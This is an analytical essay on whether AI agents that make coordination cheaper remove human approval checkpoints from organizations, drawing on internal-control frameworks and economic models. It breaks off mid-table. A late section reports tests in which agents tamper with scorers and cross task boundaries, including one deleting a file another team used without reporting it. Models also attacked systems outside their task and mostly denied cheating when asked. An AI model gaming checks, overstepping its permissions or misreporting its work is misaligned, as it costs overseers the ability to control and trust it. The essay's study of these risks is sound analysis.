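# Whether cheaper coordination through AI agents removes human checkpoints from organizations

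## What human checkpoints do in an organization

Work in an organization usually passes through several people before it takes effect. A manager signs for a purchase, and a second engineer reads a change to a program before it goes live. A checkpoint is a point in a process where a person must approve, sign, review or receive work before it goes on. Passing the work from one person or system to another is a hand-off.

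Checkpoints slow work down because people have to wait for signatures and explain the case to someone who was not involved. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks through software with little human input, can do much of that explaining and chasing. A firm that uses them may then have less reason to send work past people at all. Whether that would be a loss depends on what those people did at the checkpoints.

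Accountants and auditors call this internal control. The usual definition comes from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a joint initiative of five American professional bodies in accounting, finance and auditing. COSO's *Internal Control—Integrated Framework* defines internal control as the process by which a board, managers and other staff gain reasonable assurance that the organization will meet its objectives in operations, reporting and compliance. The assurance is not absolute because people make mistakes and can collude, and managers can override controls. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) lists the framework's five components as the control environment (the standards and tone that leaders set), risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. Most checkpoints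 are control activities.

### One invoice, from request to reconciliation

For example, a factory without AI agents might need 200 filter cartridges at $45 each, a $9,000 order. The figures are illustrative, but the purchasing steps follow textbooks and public-sector manuals.

A purchase begins with identifying that stock is low. In the accounting textbook that O'Reilly carries online, this task may fall to a warehouse attendant, an accountant who spots a likely shortage in the stock records, an operations manager planning production, or an IT system. In this example, the attendant fills in a purchase requisition with the item, quantity and date, and the department manager signs it. O'Reilly's *Risks and Controls in the Purchasing Process* treats the manager's signature or initials as evidence of authorization. The manager can also refuse. For example, another store might already have 300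 cartridges, or the plant might be about to scrap the machine that uses them next month.

The requisition goes to the purchasing department. In McGraw Hill's *Description of EarthWear's Purchasing System*, a teaching case for auditing students, purchasing agents obtain competitive bids, enter the details into a purchase-order program and send the supplier a copy. Its companion, McGraw Hill's *Flowchart of the Purchasing Process*, shows three more copies going to accounts payable (the office that processes supplier bills), the receiving department and purchasing itself. Four parties then hold the same record of what the firm ordered, so if someone alters one copy, it will no longer match the others. The purchasing agent is also well placed to notice an unusual price or a requester who keeps asking for a supplier nobody else has heard of.

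A clerk at the loading dock counts and inspects the boxes and checks them against the order. If only 180 cartridges arrive, the clerk writes 180 on the receiving report. The clerk may also send back a crushed box.

Then the supplier's invoice comes in, for 200. A clerk in accounts payable compares it with the purchase order and the receiving report, which accountants call the three-way match. Here the match fails, so the clerk holds the invoice. The match is only part of the job. The Washington State Auditor's Office's *Accounts Payable Guide* (2021) lists eleven checks for every payment, including whether the invoice is a duplicate, whether the paperwork shows a business purpose, and whether the account charged makes sense for the purchase. It also says clerks should be free to hold any payment that looks strange until someone has investigated it. One reason it gives is that fraudsters pose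 as authority figures and press for immediate payment.

The supplier corrects the bill to $8,100. A manager whose spending limit covers that amount approves it, and someone else, in finance, issues the payment. Whoever signs the check has a last chance to review the documents. Bradley University's *ATG 383, Chapter 13, Fall 1999* (1999), a set of auditing course notes, lists ways this review fails: signers do not compare the check with the order, invoice and receiving report; someone signs checks in advance; or nobody cancels the supporting documents, so the firm pays twice.

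At the end of the month, someone who had no part in the purchase reconciles the bank statement with the firm's books. The statement shows a payment of $8,100, and the ledger should show the same amount going to the same supplier. The reconciler is too late to refuse the payment but could still find one that nobody approved.

### Four functions

Up to eight people have now handled an order for filter cartridges. Much of what they passed to each other was just information. Dock staff needed to know what to expect, accounts payable what had arrived, and finance what to pay and when. Sharing this information is coordination, the part of the process that software replaces most easily, because a shared database would give dock staff the same information as the paper copy.

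Checkpoints help detect errors, such as the 20 missing cartridges. A second person helps because two people are less likely than one to make the same mistake about a transaction, according to the Center for Audit Quality's account of dividing work. The people involved also know different things. The dock clerk has seen the boxes and the department manager knows the machine, while the payables clerk has seen neither but knows what this supplier's invoices normally look like.

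Human checkpoints also deter misconduct, because people are less likely to attempt it when they expect somebody to look. The Washington State Auditor's Office recommends rolling audits of payments partly because people who know about the checking are less tempted to commit fraud. The US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Internal Control Standards* (2025), which sets rules for federal agencies, includes the same reasoning that controls can deter potential perpetrators by raising the odds of detection and prosecution. Deterrence is the hardest function to see in a firm's records, because a fraud that nobody attempted leaves no trace. An approval step that has caught nothing in five years may be useless or may be deterring fraud, and counting the errors a reviewer catches will not show which.

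The remaining function is to assign responsibility. A signature ties a decision to a named person who may later have to answer for it. AGA, an association of government accountants, asks in its payables guidance for accountability as early as possible and at every point along the chain. That is more specific than the general duty in OMB's *Circular No. A-123* (2026), the White House budget office's internal control policy, which makes each federal employee responsible for implementing internal control. An investigator could learn who let a bad $9,000 order through from the initials on the requisition, but not from a duty that everyone shares.

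One step can serve some of these functions and fail at others. A manager who signs forty requisitions without reading them detects nothing, but still takes responsibility for them and may deter a little if staff do not know they go unread. The dock clerk has a good chance of spotting an error but no authority over the purchase. So replacing a checkpoint with something that coordinates and detects just as well could still remove the other two functions.

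### Checks that somebody designed, and checks that nobody did

The three-way match, the spending limit and the bank reconciliation are designed checks. Someone decided the firm needed them, wrote them down and can test whether staff perform them. The Washington State Auditor's Office insists that organizations should not drop the three-way match to save time.

Other scrutiny is a by-product of hand-offs that exist for a different reason. The purchasing agent phones the warehouse to ask which size of cartridge to order, and learns that nobody there requested any. A payables clerk calls the dock about a missing packing slip and learns that the delivery never arrived. Neither call appears in a control manual, because its purpose was to get information.

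Some finance offices value this kind of accidental scrutiny enough to create it deliberately. The Washington State Auditor's Office's *Segregation of Duties* (2019), a handbook for local governments, recommends mandatory annual leave for finance staff at all levels, with a clear rule against holding their work until they return. It also recommends training employees in each other's tasks and rotating assignments, so that they review each other's work and detect concerns. In both cases the organization adds a hand-off it does not need for coordination so that another person checks the work.

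According to COSO, controls embedded in ordinary business processes are likely to be more effective and efficient than stand-alone ones. If so, much of an organization's control happens in the steps that look like delay, and cutting those steps may cut the control too. A firm that redesigns purchasing from its written procedures can at least see the designed checks it is deleting, but it will probably miss the informal ones people make by phone. Nobody logs those calls, so it is hard to know how much they catch.

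### Separation of duties, and what stands in for it

The most important designed check is less a step than a rule about who may perform which steps. Separation of duties, also called segregation of duties, means dividing a transaction so that no single person can both carry out and conceal an error or fraud. The classic division has four parts:

- Authorization: approving the order, the invoice or the payment.
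- Custody of assets: handling the goods, the cash or the checks.
- Record-keeping: entering the transaction in the books.
- Reconciliation: comparing the books with the bank statement or the stock on the shelf.

The Arizona General Accounting Office (2022) calls for splitting the duties of paying out public money among separate work units, or at least among separate people within one unit. The University System of Georgia's *Business Procedures Manual* never allows the same employee to issue the purchase order, match the receiving evidence and the invoice, and authorize the payment.

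Organizations separate duties because a person who holds two conflicting roles can use them to steal. A payables clerk who can also add suppliers to the system can invent one, give it a personal bank account and pay it, as the Washington State Auditor's Office warns in its handbook. A buyer who also receives the goods can order things and take them home. These conflicts arise in big organizations too. *Larger governments struggle with segregating duties, too*, also from the Washington State Auditor's Office, describes a finance office that asks departments to enter their own invoices. The people who order and receive the goods and approve the payment then also process the transaction.

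Separating duties makes fraud harder because the fraudster has to find a partner. COSO notes that this reduces but does not eliminate the risk of one person acting alone, and that managers can still override controls. Fraud is also harder to catch than error because the people committing it try to hide it. PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007), the American standard for auditing a company's internal control over financial reporting, says that controls usually run a higher risk of missing a misstatement due to fraud than one due to error.

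Auditors also sort controls by timing. A preventive control, such as the manager's approval or the match before payment, stops an unwanted event before it happens. A detective control, such as the bank reconciliation, finds the event afterwards, so its value depends on how quickly someone corrects the problem. GAO tells federal managers to consider preventive controls first because they are generally the most cost-efficient.

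Small offices often lack the staff to separate duties, so they use compensating controls, which cover a risk when the usual control is missing. In COSO's example, a salesperson can change the price file, so someone unconnected with sales periodically reviews the changes. For a town with one bookkeeper, the Washington State Auditor's Office suggests that an elected official do the independent review, or that two neighboring towns oversee each other's work. *Download your copy of the new and improved Segregation of Duties Guide* (2026) announces the second edition of the office's handbook, which has more of these options and clearer guidance on enforcing separation through technology. Compensating controls matter for AI because a firm that removes a human step can argue that it has put something else in its place. That argument can be sound only if the substitute covers the same risk.

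### The same order with an AI agent

Some of this automation predates AI agents. COSO's 2013 framework described software that approves an invoice for payment when the unit cost is within a set tolerance of the purchase order, and flags other invoices for investigation. COSO considered automated controls generally more reliable than manual ones, as long as the technology works. An AI agent can extend this automation to the steps between these documents, such as reading an email about a short delivery, comparing bids, or writing to the supplier for a corrected bill. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, 2026), COSO's guidance on generative AI, describes a design in which an agent posts transactions on its own when its confidence is above a threshold and queues the others for a person.

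Suppose the factory gives such an agent access to its stock records, purchasing system and bank.

| Step | What the agent does | Could the human step go? | What might go with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Tracks stock and drafts the requisition | Yes, for routine items | The manager's knowledge of the machine; a name behind the need |
| Purchase order | Collects bids and places the order | Yes, with suppliers already on file | The buyer's doubts about an odd supplier |
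| Receipt | Compares the count with the order | Mostly no; someone still handles the boxes | Little, while a person does the counting |
| Matching | Compares the documents for every invoice | Yes, apart from exceptions | The discretion to hold a bill that matches but looks wrong |
| Approval | Applies the spending limit | Yes, below a threshold | A refusal, and a signature |
| Payment | Schedules and releases the money | Yes, given bank access | The last look |
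| Reconciliation | Compares bank and ledger | Yes, technically | Independence, if the same agent did the earlier steps |

In the leanest version, one person counts boxes at the dock and another works through a queue of exceptions. If the firm also drops the queue and has someone read only a monthly summary, the steps after the dock form an AI chain, which is a series of steps done by AI with a human reviewing only the last output.

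Coordination in this factory would take almost no effort. The agent might well catch more errors like the one in the example, since it compares every line of every invoice, however repetitive the work is. It would probably catch fewer of the errors that only someone who knows the plant would recognize. The statistical argument for a second check also weakens if a copy of the same model does the checking, because two copies are more likely than two people to make the same mistake.

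The agent removes the separation of duties. It now issues the purchase order, matches the receiving evidence and the invoice, and authorizes the payment, a combination that the University System of Georgia forbids for any one employee. An agent has no debts and no personal bank account to divert money into, so the usual motive for theft is missing. But a person who can change its instructions, or deceive it with a forged invoice, can use all of those roles at once without recruiting a colleague. If the factory pays $9,000 for cartridges that never arrived, there are no initials to show who approved the payment.

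This raises two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether firms will remove these steps once they no longer need people to carry the information. That depends on costs and incentives, so the natural place to begin is transaction-cost economics, which studies what it costs to arrange, monitor and enforce exchanges. The second is what firms would lose by removing the steps, which depends on how much error and misconduct they stop. Removing them could look right in a firm's own accounts even if the firm misjudged that loss, because it can easily count the hours spent waiting for a signature but not the frauds that the signature discouraged.

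## What transaction-cost economics predicts

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people could buy whatever they need from each other. A factory could hire one contractor each morning to count boxes and another to check invoices. It employs clerks instead because using a market means finding out prices, agreeing on terms and writing a contract for every job. The costs of these steps are called transaction costs, and they are separate from the cost of producing the goods or doing the work. Inside a firm, a manager can tell the clerk what to do. Giving orders has costs too, and they rise as the firm grows. Coase argued that a firm takes on work until organizing one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market.

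Coase was explaining where a firm ends, but the same comparison works for a single approval. An approval is one way of arranging a transaction among several, and a firm may choose differently when costs change. Oliver Williamson explained what makes one arrangement cheaper than another, most fully in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). He relied mainly on these ideas:

- Bounded rationality. People try to act sensibly, but they cannot foresee everything or take in everything they hear, so their contracts and instructions have gaps.
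- Opportunism. Some people pursue their own interest by deceit or by withholding information, and nobody can reliably tell in advance who will.
- Asset specificity. Some investments are worth much more in one relationship than in any other. If a supplier spends $40,000 on a mold that fits only this factory's cartridges, the factory can demand a lower price afterwards, because the supplier has no other use for the mold.

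Trouble arises when limited foresight, possible dishonesty and specialized equipment occur together. People with perfect foresight could write a contract that covered every case, and honest people could rely on a general promise to be fair. Without the special mold, a supplier who felt cheated could sell to someone else. Where all three conditions hold, Williamson expected firms to choose the form of governance (a market purchase, a long contract or direct authority) with the lowest total of production and transaction costs. An approval that looks like overhead can therefore still be the cheapest arrangement if removing it would lead to more theft or disputes.

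### Coordination and opportunism as reasons for a checkpoint

Some checkpoints exist because knowledge is scattered. Even if everyone in a firm were honest, someone would still need to tell the dock staff which deliveries to expect. Other checkpoints exist because people may lie or steal. For example, the rule that the employee who orders goods may not also receive them conveys no information, so in an honest firm it would only slow work down.

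Cheaper coordination removes the reason to send the receiving dock a copy of the purchase order. But it does not stop people from lying in their messages, and a buyer who also receives the goods can steal them just as easily when the paperwork is instant.

The value of catching honest mistakes depends on how often the work is wrong. An agent that makes fewer mistakes than a clerk therefore weakens the case for checking the work, but a cheaper way of sending the same work does not.

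Many steps serve several of these purposes at once, so a firm that thinks of a manager's signature only as a slow way to send a message to purchasing will overlook its other purposes.

Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen dealt with approvals more directly in *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983). They split a decision into four steps: initiation (proposing something), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation, and monitoring (measuring how it went and rewarding people accordingly). They called initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control". In the factory, decision management is done by the attendant who requests cartridges and the agent who buys them, and decision control by the manager who signs and the person who reconciles the bank statement.

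Fama and Jensen argued that whether a firm should separate management from control depends on who bears the loss from a bad decision. The owner of a corner shop pays for every bad purchase, so requiring a second signature would add little. In a large company, the shareholders bear the loss when an employee orders $9,000 of useless cartridges. Fama and Jensen predicted that organizations whose decision-makers bear little of the loss will give ratification and monitoring to other people. The same reasoning applies to a board that approves the chief executive's plans.

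Fama and Jensen's argument is hard to apply to AI agents. An agent bears none of the loss from its decisions, which seems to make separate ratification more important. But Fama and Jensen worried about people who bear no loss because such people may serve their own interests, and an agent might have none. Until someone finds out how agents behave, the argument could make separate ratification either more or less important.

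### When a checkpoint pays for itself

The theory can be turned into a rough rule for any single checkpoint. A firm that minimizes its expected costs keeps the checkpoint if

p × d × L > c + w

where p is the chance that a transaction would be bad if nobody checked, d is the share of bad transactions that the checkpoint catches or deters, L is the loss from a bad transaction that goes through, c is the cost of the reviewer's time, and w is the cost of the delay.

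Suppose one order in 200 would be bad without a manager's approval (p = 0.5%), the approval catches or deters 60% of those, and each bad order would cost $5,000. The approval is worth 0.005 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $15 per order. These figures are illustrative, and the result changes several times as AI enters the process.

| Situation | Benefit to the firm | Reviewer's time (c) | Delay (w) | Total cost | The firm |
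|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI agents | $15 | $12 | $1 | $13 | keeps the check |
| AI speeds up the surrounding work | $15 | $12 | $10 | $22 | drops it |
| AI also shortens the review | $15 | $4 | $10 | $14 | keeps it |
| Outsiders bear half the loss | $7.50 | $4 | $10 | $14 | drops it, though society would keep it |

In the second row, people are as honest as before and the manager is as good at spotting trouble. The only change is that waiting for the manager does more harm. When collecting bids took three days, a request could wait an afternoon for the manager without delaying the order. Once an agent collects the bids in ten minutes, that afternoon is nearly the whole wait. Removing the manager saves even more time if it lets several AI steps run together as an AI chain.

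The third row assumes that AI also helps the manager, for example by putting the stock level, the bids and the supplier's history on one page. The outcome therefore depends on whether AI speeds up review as well as the work being reviewed. A firm that buys agents for its purchasing staff but nothing for its approvers is in the second row.

The margin in the third row is thin. At a total cost of $14, the check pays only if the manager catches or deters at least 56% of bad orders. Reading an agent's summary instead of the original documents saves $8 of the manager's time, but if it also lowers the share caught or deterred from 60% to 55%, the check costs more than it saves. A drop of that size is plausible because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking.

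If the potential loss grows with the size of the order, firms can also require approval only for larger orders. At a total cost of $13, approval is worthwhile when the loss would exceed about $4,300, and at $22 when it would exceed about $7,300. The rule therefore suggests higher approval limits more than an end to approvals, with a person still signing off on large orders but not small ones.

Williamson compared alternative arrangements with each other, so an approval also has to be compared with checking orders afterwards. Reviewing a random tenth of orders after payment, at $4 per review, would cost an average of 40 cents per order and delay nobody. If the prospect of review prevents even 20% of the losses, it saves $5 per order, for a net gain of $4.60, compared with $1 for the approval in the third row. A firm could therefore drop an approval that yields a net gain because later review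 yields a larger one, and it would accept more bad orders as a result.

This assumes that the firm knows p and d, which it probably doesn't. Suppose the manager catches 20% of bad orders, and another 40% are never placed because employees expect a manager to look. The firm's records show one bad order caught in every thousand, which is worth $5 per order. On that evidence, the approval was already a waste of money at $13. The true benefit is $15 per order, but the firm could measure it only by removing the check and seeing what people do.

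### Losses that fall on outsiders

In the last row of the table, outsiders bear half the loss. They might be customers whose data leaks or investors who relied on false accounts. The firm counts only its own $2,500 share, so the check is worth $7.50 to the firm and $15 to the firm and outsiders combined.

That gap existed before AI. With half the loss falling on outsiders, the firm would have dropped the check even at $13. But costlier delay widens the range of orders for which the firm's interests differ from society's. At a total cost of $13, they differ when the loss would be between roughly $4,300 and $8,700. At $22, the range is about $7,300 to $14,700.

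Agents may also create a new kind of outside loss. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that many firms may run copies of the same agent, so their mistakes could coincide rather than cancel out across the economy. It cites as a precedent the 2010 "Flash Crash", in which automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. No single firm has a reason to include its contribution to such an event in L. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) gives a more everyday example. It makes sense for each job applicant to have an agent write tailored cover letters, but employers then get many more applications and face higher screening costs.

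The usual remedy is to make the firm pay for the harm, so that its calculation includes the full $5,000. This may be harder with agents. Hadfield and Koh explain that few legal systems hold people liable for actions they could not foresee or control, and a user who gives an agent a very general goal may have little control over how the agent pursues it. They discuss requiring every agent that makes contracts to be registered to an identified person or company that is liable for everything the agent does, or treating agents somewhat like corporations, with assets of their own that a court can seize. Under either scheme, somebody would have a financial reason to keep checks that the firm would otherwise drop.

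### Smaller firms, bigger firms and headless ones

Most recent work on agents and transaction costs is about Coase's original question, the boundary of the firm. Shahidi and colleagues observe that agents could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low marginal cost, and they expect large shifts in what firms make and what they buy. In their account, agents first help people with particular tasks, then take over whole tasks while people move towards judgment, oversight and relationships. Firms then reorganize work around what agents can do, and some tasks disappear.

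A firm can lose a human checkpoint without deciding to remove it. If a factory buys invoice matching from an outside service, it no longer needs a payables department. It also loses the clerk who used to phone the dock about a missing packing slip, and those calls were a check that nobody had designed. Shahidi and colleagues still see a role for human decisions. One of the main design problems they identify is teaching agents when to act alone and when to defer to the person they work for.

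Hadfield and Koh consider the opposite possibility, that cheaper coordination makes large firms easier to run. Large firms spend heavily on communication and supervision because human communication is slow and most people would rather not work. Agents exchange information almost instantly, and designers could in principle build them not to shirk, which would make monitoring unnecessary. If so, checkpoints would no longer be needed to coordinate work or prevent opportunism, at least for work that agents do.

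Hadfield and Koh give good reasons to doubt it in the same chapter. Developers cannot specify everything they want from an agent, just as parties to a contract cannot cover every case. As a result, they write, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Agents may also find ways to cheat that people cannot detect. An agent that never shirks can still pursue the wrong goal, in which case it needs more monitoring than a lazy one.

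Hadfield and Koh also ask who should decide last, using a model by Zhong (2025). Each person or agent in a chain may correct an existing error or introduce a new one. The best order depends on the ratio of the first probability to the second, and whoever has the highest ratio should go last. For example, a manager who corrects 60% of errors and spoils 2% of good decisions has a ratio of 30. An agent that corrects 80% and also spoils 2% has a ratio of 40, so the agent should review the manager's decisions. They think the last decision-maker is likely to be human for now, but that this isn't inevitable. The ratio covers only error rates, though, and leaves out whether a reviewer must answer for the result or has a reason to let an error through.

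*The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) makes the boldest forecast. It predicts firms in which a person states a goal through an AI interface, a thin layer of shared protocols turns the goal into permitted actions, and a market of small specialized agents does the work. Most of the managers who used to coordinate that work would be gone. Klein and Wieczorek disclose that they founded a company that builds infrastructure for such firms.

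Their argument is about how costs grow. If ten software systems each need a separate connection to every other, the firm maintains 45 connections. With a hundred systems it maintains 4,950. If each connects once to a shared protocol, the numbers are 10 and 100. The remaining problem is checking the results. With one letter changed to avoid a clash with the rule above, the cost of checking a task is

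b × k^γ + g × q × k²

where k is the number of agents involved and b and g are constants. The exponent γ is below 1 if the firm can reuse the same tests across tasks. The last term covers results that have to agree with each other, and q is the share of agents whose results do. When k doubles from 3 to 6, the last term quadruples, while the first grows by only about 41% if γ is 0.5.

The three-way match requires this kind of agreement between the order, the receiving report and the invoice. Klein and Wieczorek accept that their model does not work well for core ledgers and settlement, where correctness means strict consistency. The model therefore applies much better to the factory's search for suppliers than to its payments. They also keep confirmations before irreversible actions, and expect governance to shrink into standard contracts and automatic policy checks rather than vanish.

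Klein and Wieczorek assume that audit and policy checks cost the same per task before and after the change, so their model doesn't show that these checks get cheaper. They also say that they assert γ < 1 rather than derive it, and their evidence from working systems is anecdotal so far.

Their treatment of liability is more convincing. The cost of letting an agent act is the computing cost plus the chance of a mistake times the harm it would do (p × L in the rule above). A wrong $9,000 payment still costs $9,000 even if computing becomes almost free. For contracts, settlements and regulatory filings, they expect liability to be far larger than the computing bill. Some mid-sized firms might then survive as "trust boutiques", which let agents do the work and sell their willingness to answer for it. Such firms would need far fewer people than firms that do the work themselves.

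### Who can answer for the work

*Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) bases its whole theory on the willingness to answer for work. It distinguishes the interface boundary, where users start and route work, from the accountability boundary, where responsibility, evidence, review and sign-off sit. Agents can move the interface boundary without moving the accountability boundary. A lawyer may let an outside agent find every citation in a brief, but remains responsible for the brief after filing it.

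Hydari and Muzaffar use the term "accountability assets" for the resources that keep accountability in place, including evidence trails, review routines, permissions, escalation procedures and professional sign-off. These assets are valuable because they allow someone to defend the output afterwards. A general-purpose agent may produce an excellent audit conclusion, but if nobody can document how the agent reached it, Hydari and Muzaffar consider it worthless, not just less valuable.

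A firm can hand a task over completely if the output is cheap to verify and responsibility for it can move to someone else through a contract, a warranty or insurance. An outside agent can read the figures off a standard invoice, for example, because they are cheap to verify and a supplier can guarantee their accuracy. If verification is costly or responsibility cannot move, the firm keeps control of the evidence and the sign-off. Many firms will hand over some tasks and keep control of others. The factory might buy document reading from outside but keep supplier approval and payment sign-off.

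The decision rule leaves out the value of a signature as a record. Even if the signer catches nothing, a signature may be worth having because it lets the firm defend the payment to an auditor or a court. In the second row of the table, the approval cost $22 and prevented $15 of losses, so the firm would keep it if a signed record were worth at least $7 per order.

A checkpoint that a firm keeps for accountability may not catch many errors. Hydari and Muzaffar's argument predicts that a person will still sign off on decisions, but it doesn't predict that the person will read them first. Klein and Wieczorek describe their trust boutiques as a "moral crumple zone", a term for people who absorb the blame when an automated system fails. A firm could satisfy its need for accountability by paying one person to sign for thousands of decisions, but that person would miss most of the errors the checkpoint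 used to catch.

Hydari and Muzaffar also warn about "rule debt", which builds up when a firm's decision rules move out of its official systems and into informal instructions to agents. If someone at the factory tells the agent to pay a trusted supplier without waiting for the receiving report, that changes internal control, but the instruction has no owner, version history or test. The firm remains responsible for the payments that follow. A year later, it may have hundreds of these instructions and no list of them.

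Their theory has no data behind it yet, only worked illustrations from fields such as audit, law and procurement. In the theory, the accountability boundary can also move. Certification and insurance can make responsibility easier to transfer, and better tests can make outputs easier to verify. They point to automated investment advice, which grew within the existing rules for investment advisers after regulators explained what they expected. After a serious failure, customers would again ask for evidence and sign-off, even where they kept using outside agents.

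### Whether agents distort information

Many predictions in favor of removing checkpoints assume that agents are more honest than people. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) states this assumption openly. In its model, a firm gives a task to an AI agent instead of a person if the agent's cost plus a penalty for risk is less than the person's cost. The penalty covers lost accountability, because an organization cannot sanction an agent as it can an employee, and this can keep people in a role even when the agent is cheaper. However, the model minimizes the organization's own costs, so harm to outsiders counts only if it leads to a fine, a lawsuit or a damaged reputation.

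The premise about honesty affects the cost of hierarchy because reports lose accuracy as they pass up through layers of management. If each layer passes on 90% of what matters, three layers pass on about 73%. Banerjee and Singh represent this and other coordination problems with a cost that multiplies at each level. With D layers of managers, a manager n levels above the line workers costs (1 + r₀D)^n times as much as a line worker. For illustration, with three layers and r₀ = 0.1, the top manager costs 1.3³, or about 2.2, times as much as a line worker.

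Banerjee and Singh assume that r₀ is no higher for AI agents than for people, partly because, they claim, agents "do not distort information strategically". If r₀ for agents were 0.05, the top multiple would be about 1.5 and the advantage of agents would grow with every layer, which is why the model predicts flatter organizations. But if agents' reports needed so much checking that r₀ rose to 0.15, the multiple would be about 3.0 and the advantage would shrink with every layer. Banerjee and Singh acknowledge that whether the inequality holds in a given organization is an empirical question.

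An AI agent can serve somebody else's interests without having any of its own. Shahidi and colleagues note that an agent supplied by a shopping platform may steer purchases towards what suits the platform. A factory that lets a marketplace's agent compare bids faces the same conflict of interest as one whose buyer takes commissions from a supplier, although no individual is acting dishonestly.

Agents also cheat without anyone asking them to. The AI security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. One measure in the tracker is the share of runs in which agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios and covering 20 models. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).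 In one run, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

Cheating rates varied widely between models. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Gray Swan lists Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%.

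These rates can't be used directly as p in the decision rule, because Gray Swan wrote its scenarios to find out whether agents cheat, and most purchases may offer no useful shortcut. If one order in twenty does offer one, and an agent cheats on those orders as often as it did in the tests, then with d still at 60% and L at $5,000, a checkpoint against the agent's own cheating would be worth the following amounts.

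| Model | Runs with cheating | Value of the checkpoint per order | Worth a total cost of $14? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | $1.20 | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | $6.15 | No |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | $12.00 | No |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | $76.35 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | $94.20 | Yes |

The one-in-twenty figure is a guess, and mistakes, forged invoices and dishonest employees would all make the check more valuable. Still, the choice of model could matter more than any change a firm makes to c or w. A firm that drops an approval while using one model may need to bring it back if it later switches to a cheaper model.

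Cheating on a task is also not quite the same as distorting information, though tests by the UK's AI Security Institute come closer to showing distortion. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), the institute reported in July 2026 that all five frontier models it had tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the same tests, puts the rates between 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview and 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. The models looked up solutions online, attacked systems outside the task, and probed the testing software for leaked answers. The institute cautioned that this behavior does not necessarily mean that a model intends to deceive as a person would.

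For internal control, whether an agent's report is accurate matters more than whether the agent intended to mislead. The premise that agents do not distort information is false as a general claim. The weaker inequality in Banerjee and Singh's model, that agents distort information less than employees do, may still hold for the best AI models, since employees distort information too and these tests did not measure how often people would cheat on the same tasks. It is much less plausible for an AI model that cheats in half of its runs.

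The UK results also bear on d, the share of bad transactions that a reviewer stops. In those tests, neither asking the models nor reading their written reasoning revealed all of the cheating. The $4 review in the decision rule depends on the manager reading a summary instead of the documents. If the agent that placed the order also writes the summary, the manager is relying on a model's account of its own actions, which proved unreliable in these tests.

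## A formal model in which AI removes checkpoints

The decision rule from transaction-cost economics applies to one checkpoint at a time. A firm that gives AI several steps in a row must decide on several checkpoints together, because dropping one review changes what the next reviewer sees. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models that decision. In the model, a firm cuts human reviews only to save labor costs. It may give AI a step that people do better, because keeping a person there would require an extra review.

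### Manual, augmented and automated steps

The model treats work as a fixed sequence of steps, all of which the firm must complete. The firm chooses how to carry out each step:

- Manual: a person does the step without AI.
- Augmented: AI does the step, and a person writes the request and checks the result.
- Automated: AI does the step and passes the result straight to another AI step, so nobody looks at it in between.

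Automated steps therefore occur only inside an AI chain, where a person checks the last output. For example, a data scientist might define a business question, fetch the data, run an analysis, draft a report and present it. If AI does the middle three steps, the scientist checks only the draft.

AI sometimes fails. In the model, the person who checks the output always notices and asks again until AI succeeds. At a success rate of q, this takes 1/q attempts on average, so a step that succeeds half the time needs two. In a chain, every step has to succeed in the same attempt, so the success rates multiply:

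expected human time = t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where t is the time a person needs to request and review the last step's output once, and q₁ to qₙ are the success rates of the steps. Review times for the earlier steps do not appear in the formula because nobody reviews those steps.

### Why review becomes a fixed cost

Suppose a process has three steps, AI succeeds at each one 95% of the time, and each review takes 10 minutes.

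| Arrangement | Calculation | Expected human time |
|---|---|---|
| A review after every step | 3 × 10 / 0.95 | 31.6 minutes |
| One chain, reviewed at the end | 10 / 0.95³ | 11.7 minutes |

Only about 86% of attempts get all three steps right, so the person has to restart the chain more often, but each failure adds only one 10-minute review. An extra step needs no review of its own and only makes a repeat more likely, so the firm saves time by spreading each review over more steps. With ten steps, separate reviews would take 105 minutes, and reviewing them as one chain would take 17.

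In the model, chaining AI steps can save time even when AI is not very reliable. With three steps, reviewing once at the end takes less time than reviewing every step whenever 10/q³ is less than 30/q, which means a success rate above about 58% per step. At 60%, nearly four in five attempts at the whole chain fail, but the chain still takes an average of 46 minutes, compared with 50 when every step is reviewed.

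This result depends on the assumption that a review takes equally long whatever came before it. Demirer and colleagues argue that checking a report takes the same effort whether AI only drafted it or also ran the analysis behind it. They add that a little extra review time for each step in the chain would not change the logic. In the example above, the final review could take up to 27 minutes before three separate reviews became quicker.

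### When AI gets a step that people do better

Because of chaining, a firm may not give every step to whoever does it at the lowest cost, although economists usually expect it to. The paper shows this with a numerical example. The times are in arbitrary units, which can be read as minutes.

| Step | Person working alone | One AI attempt, with review | AI success rate | Expected time with AI and review |
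|---|---|---|---|---|
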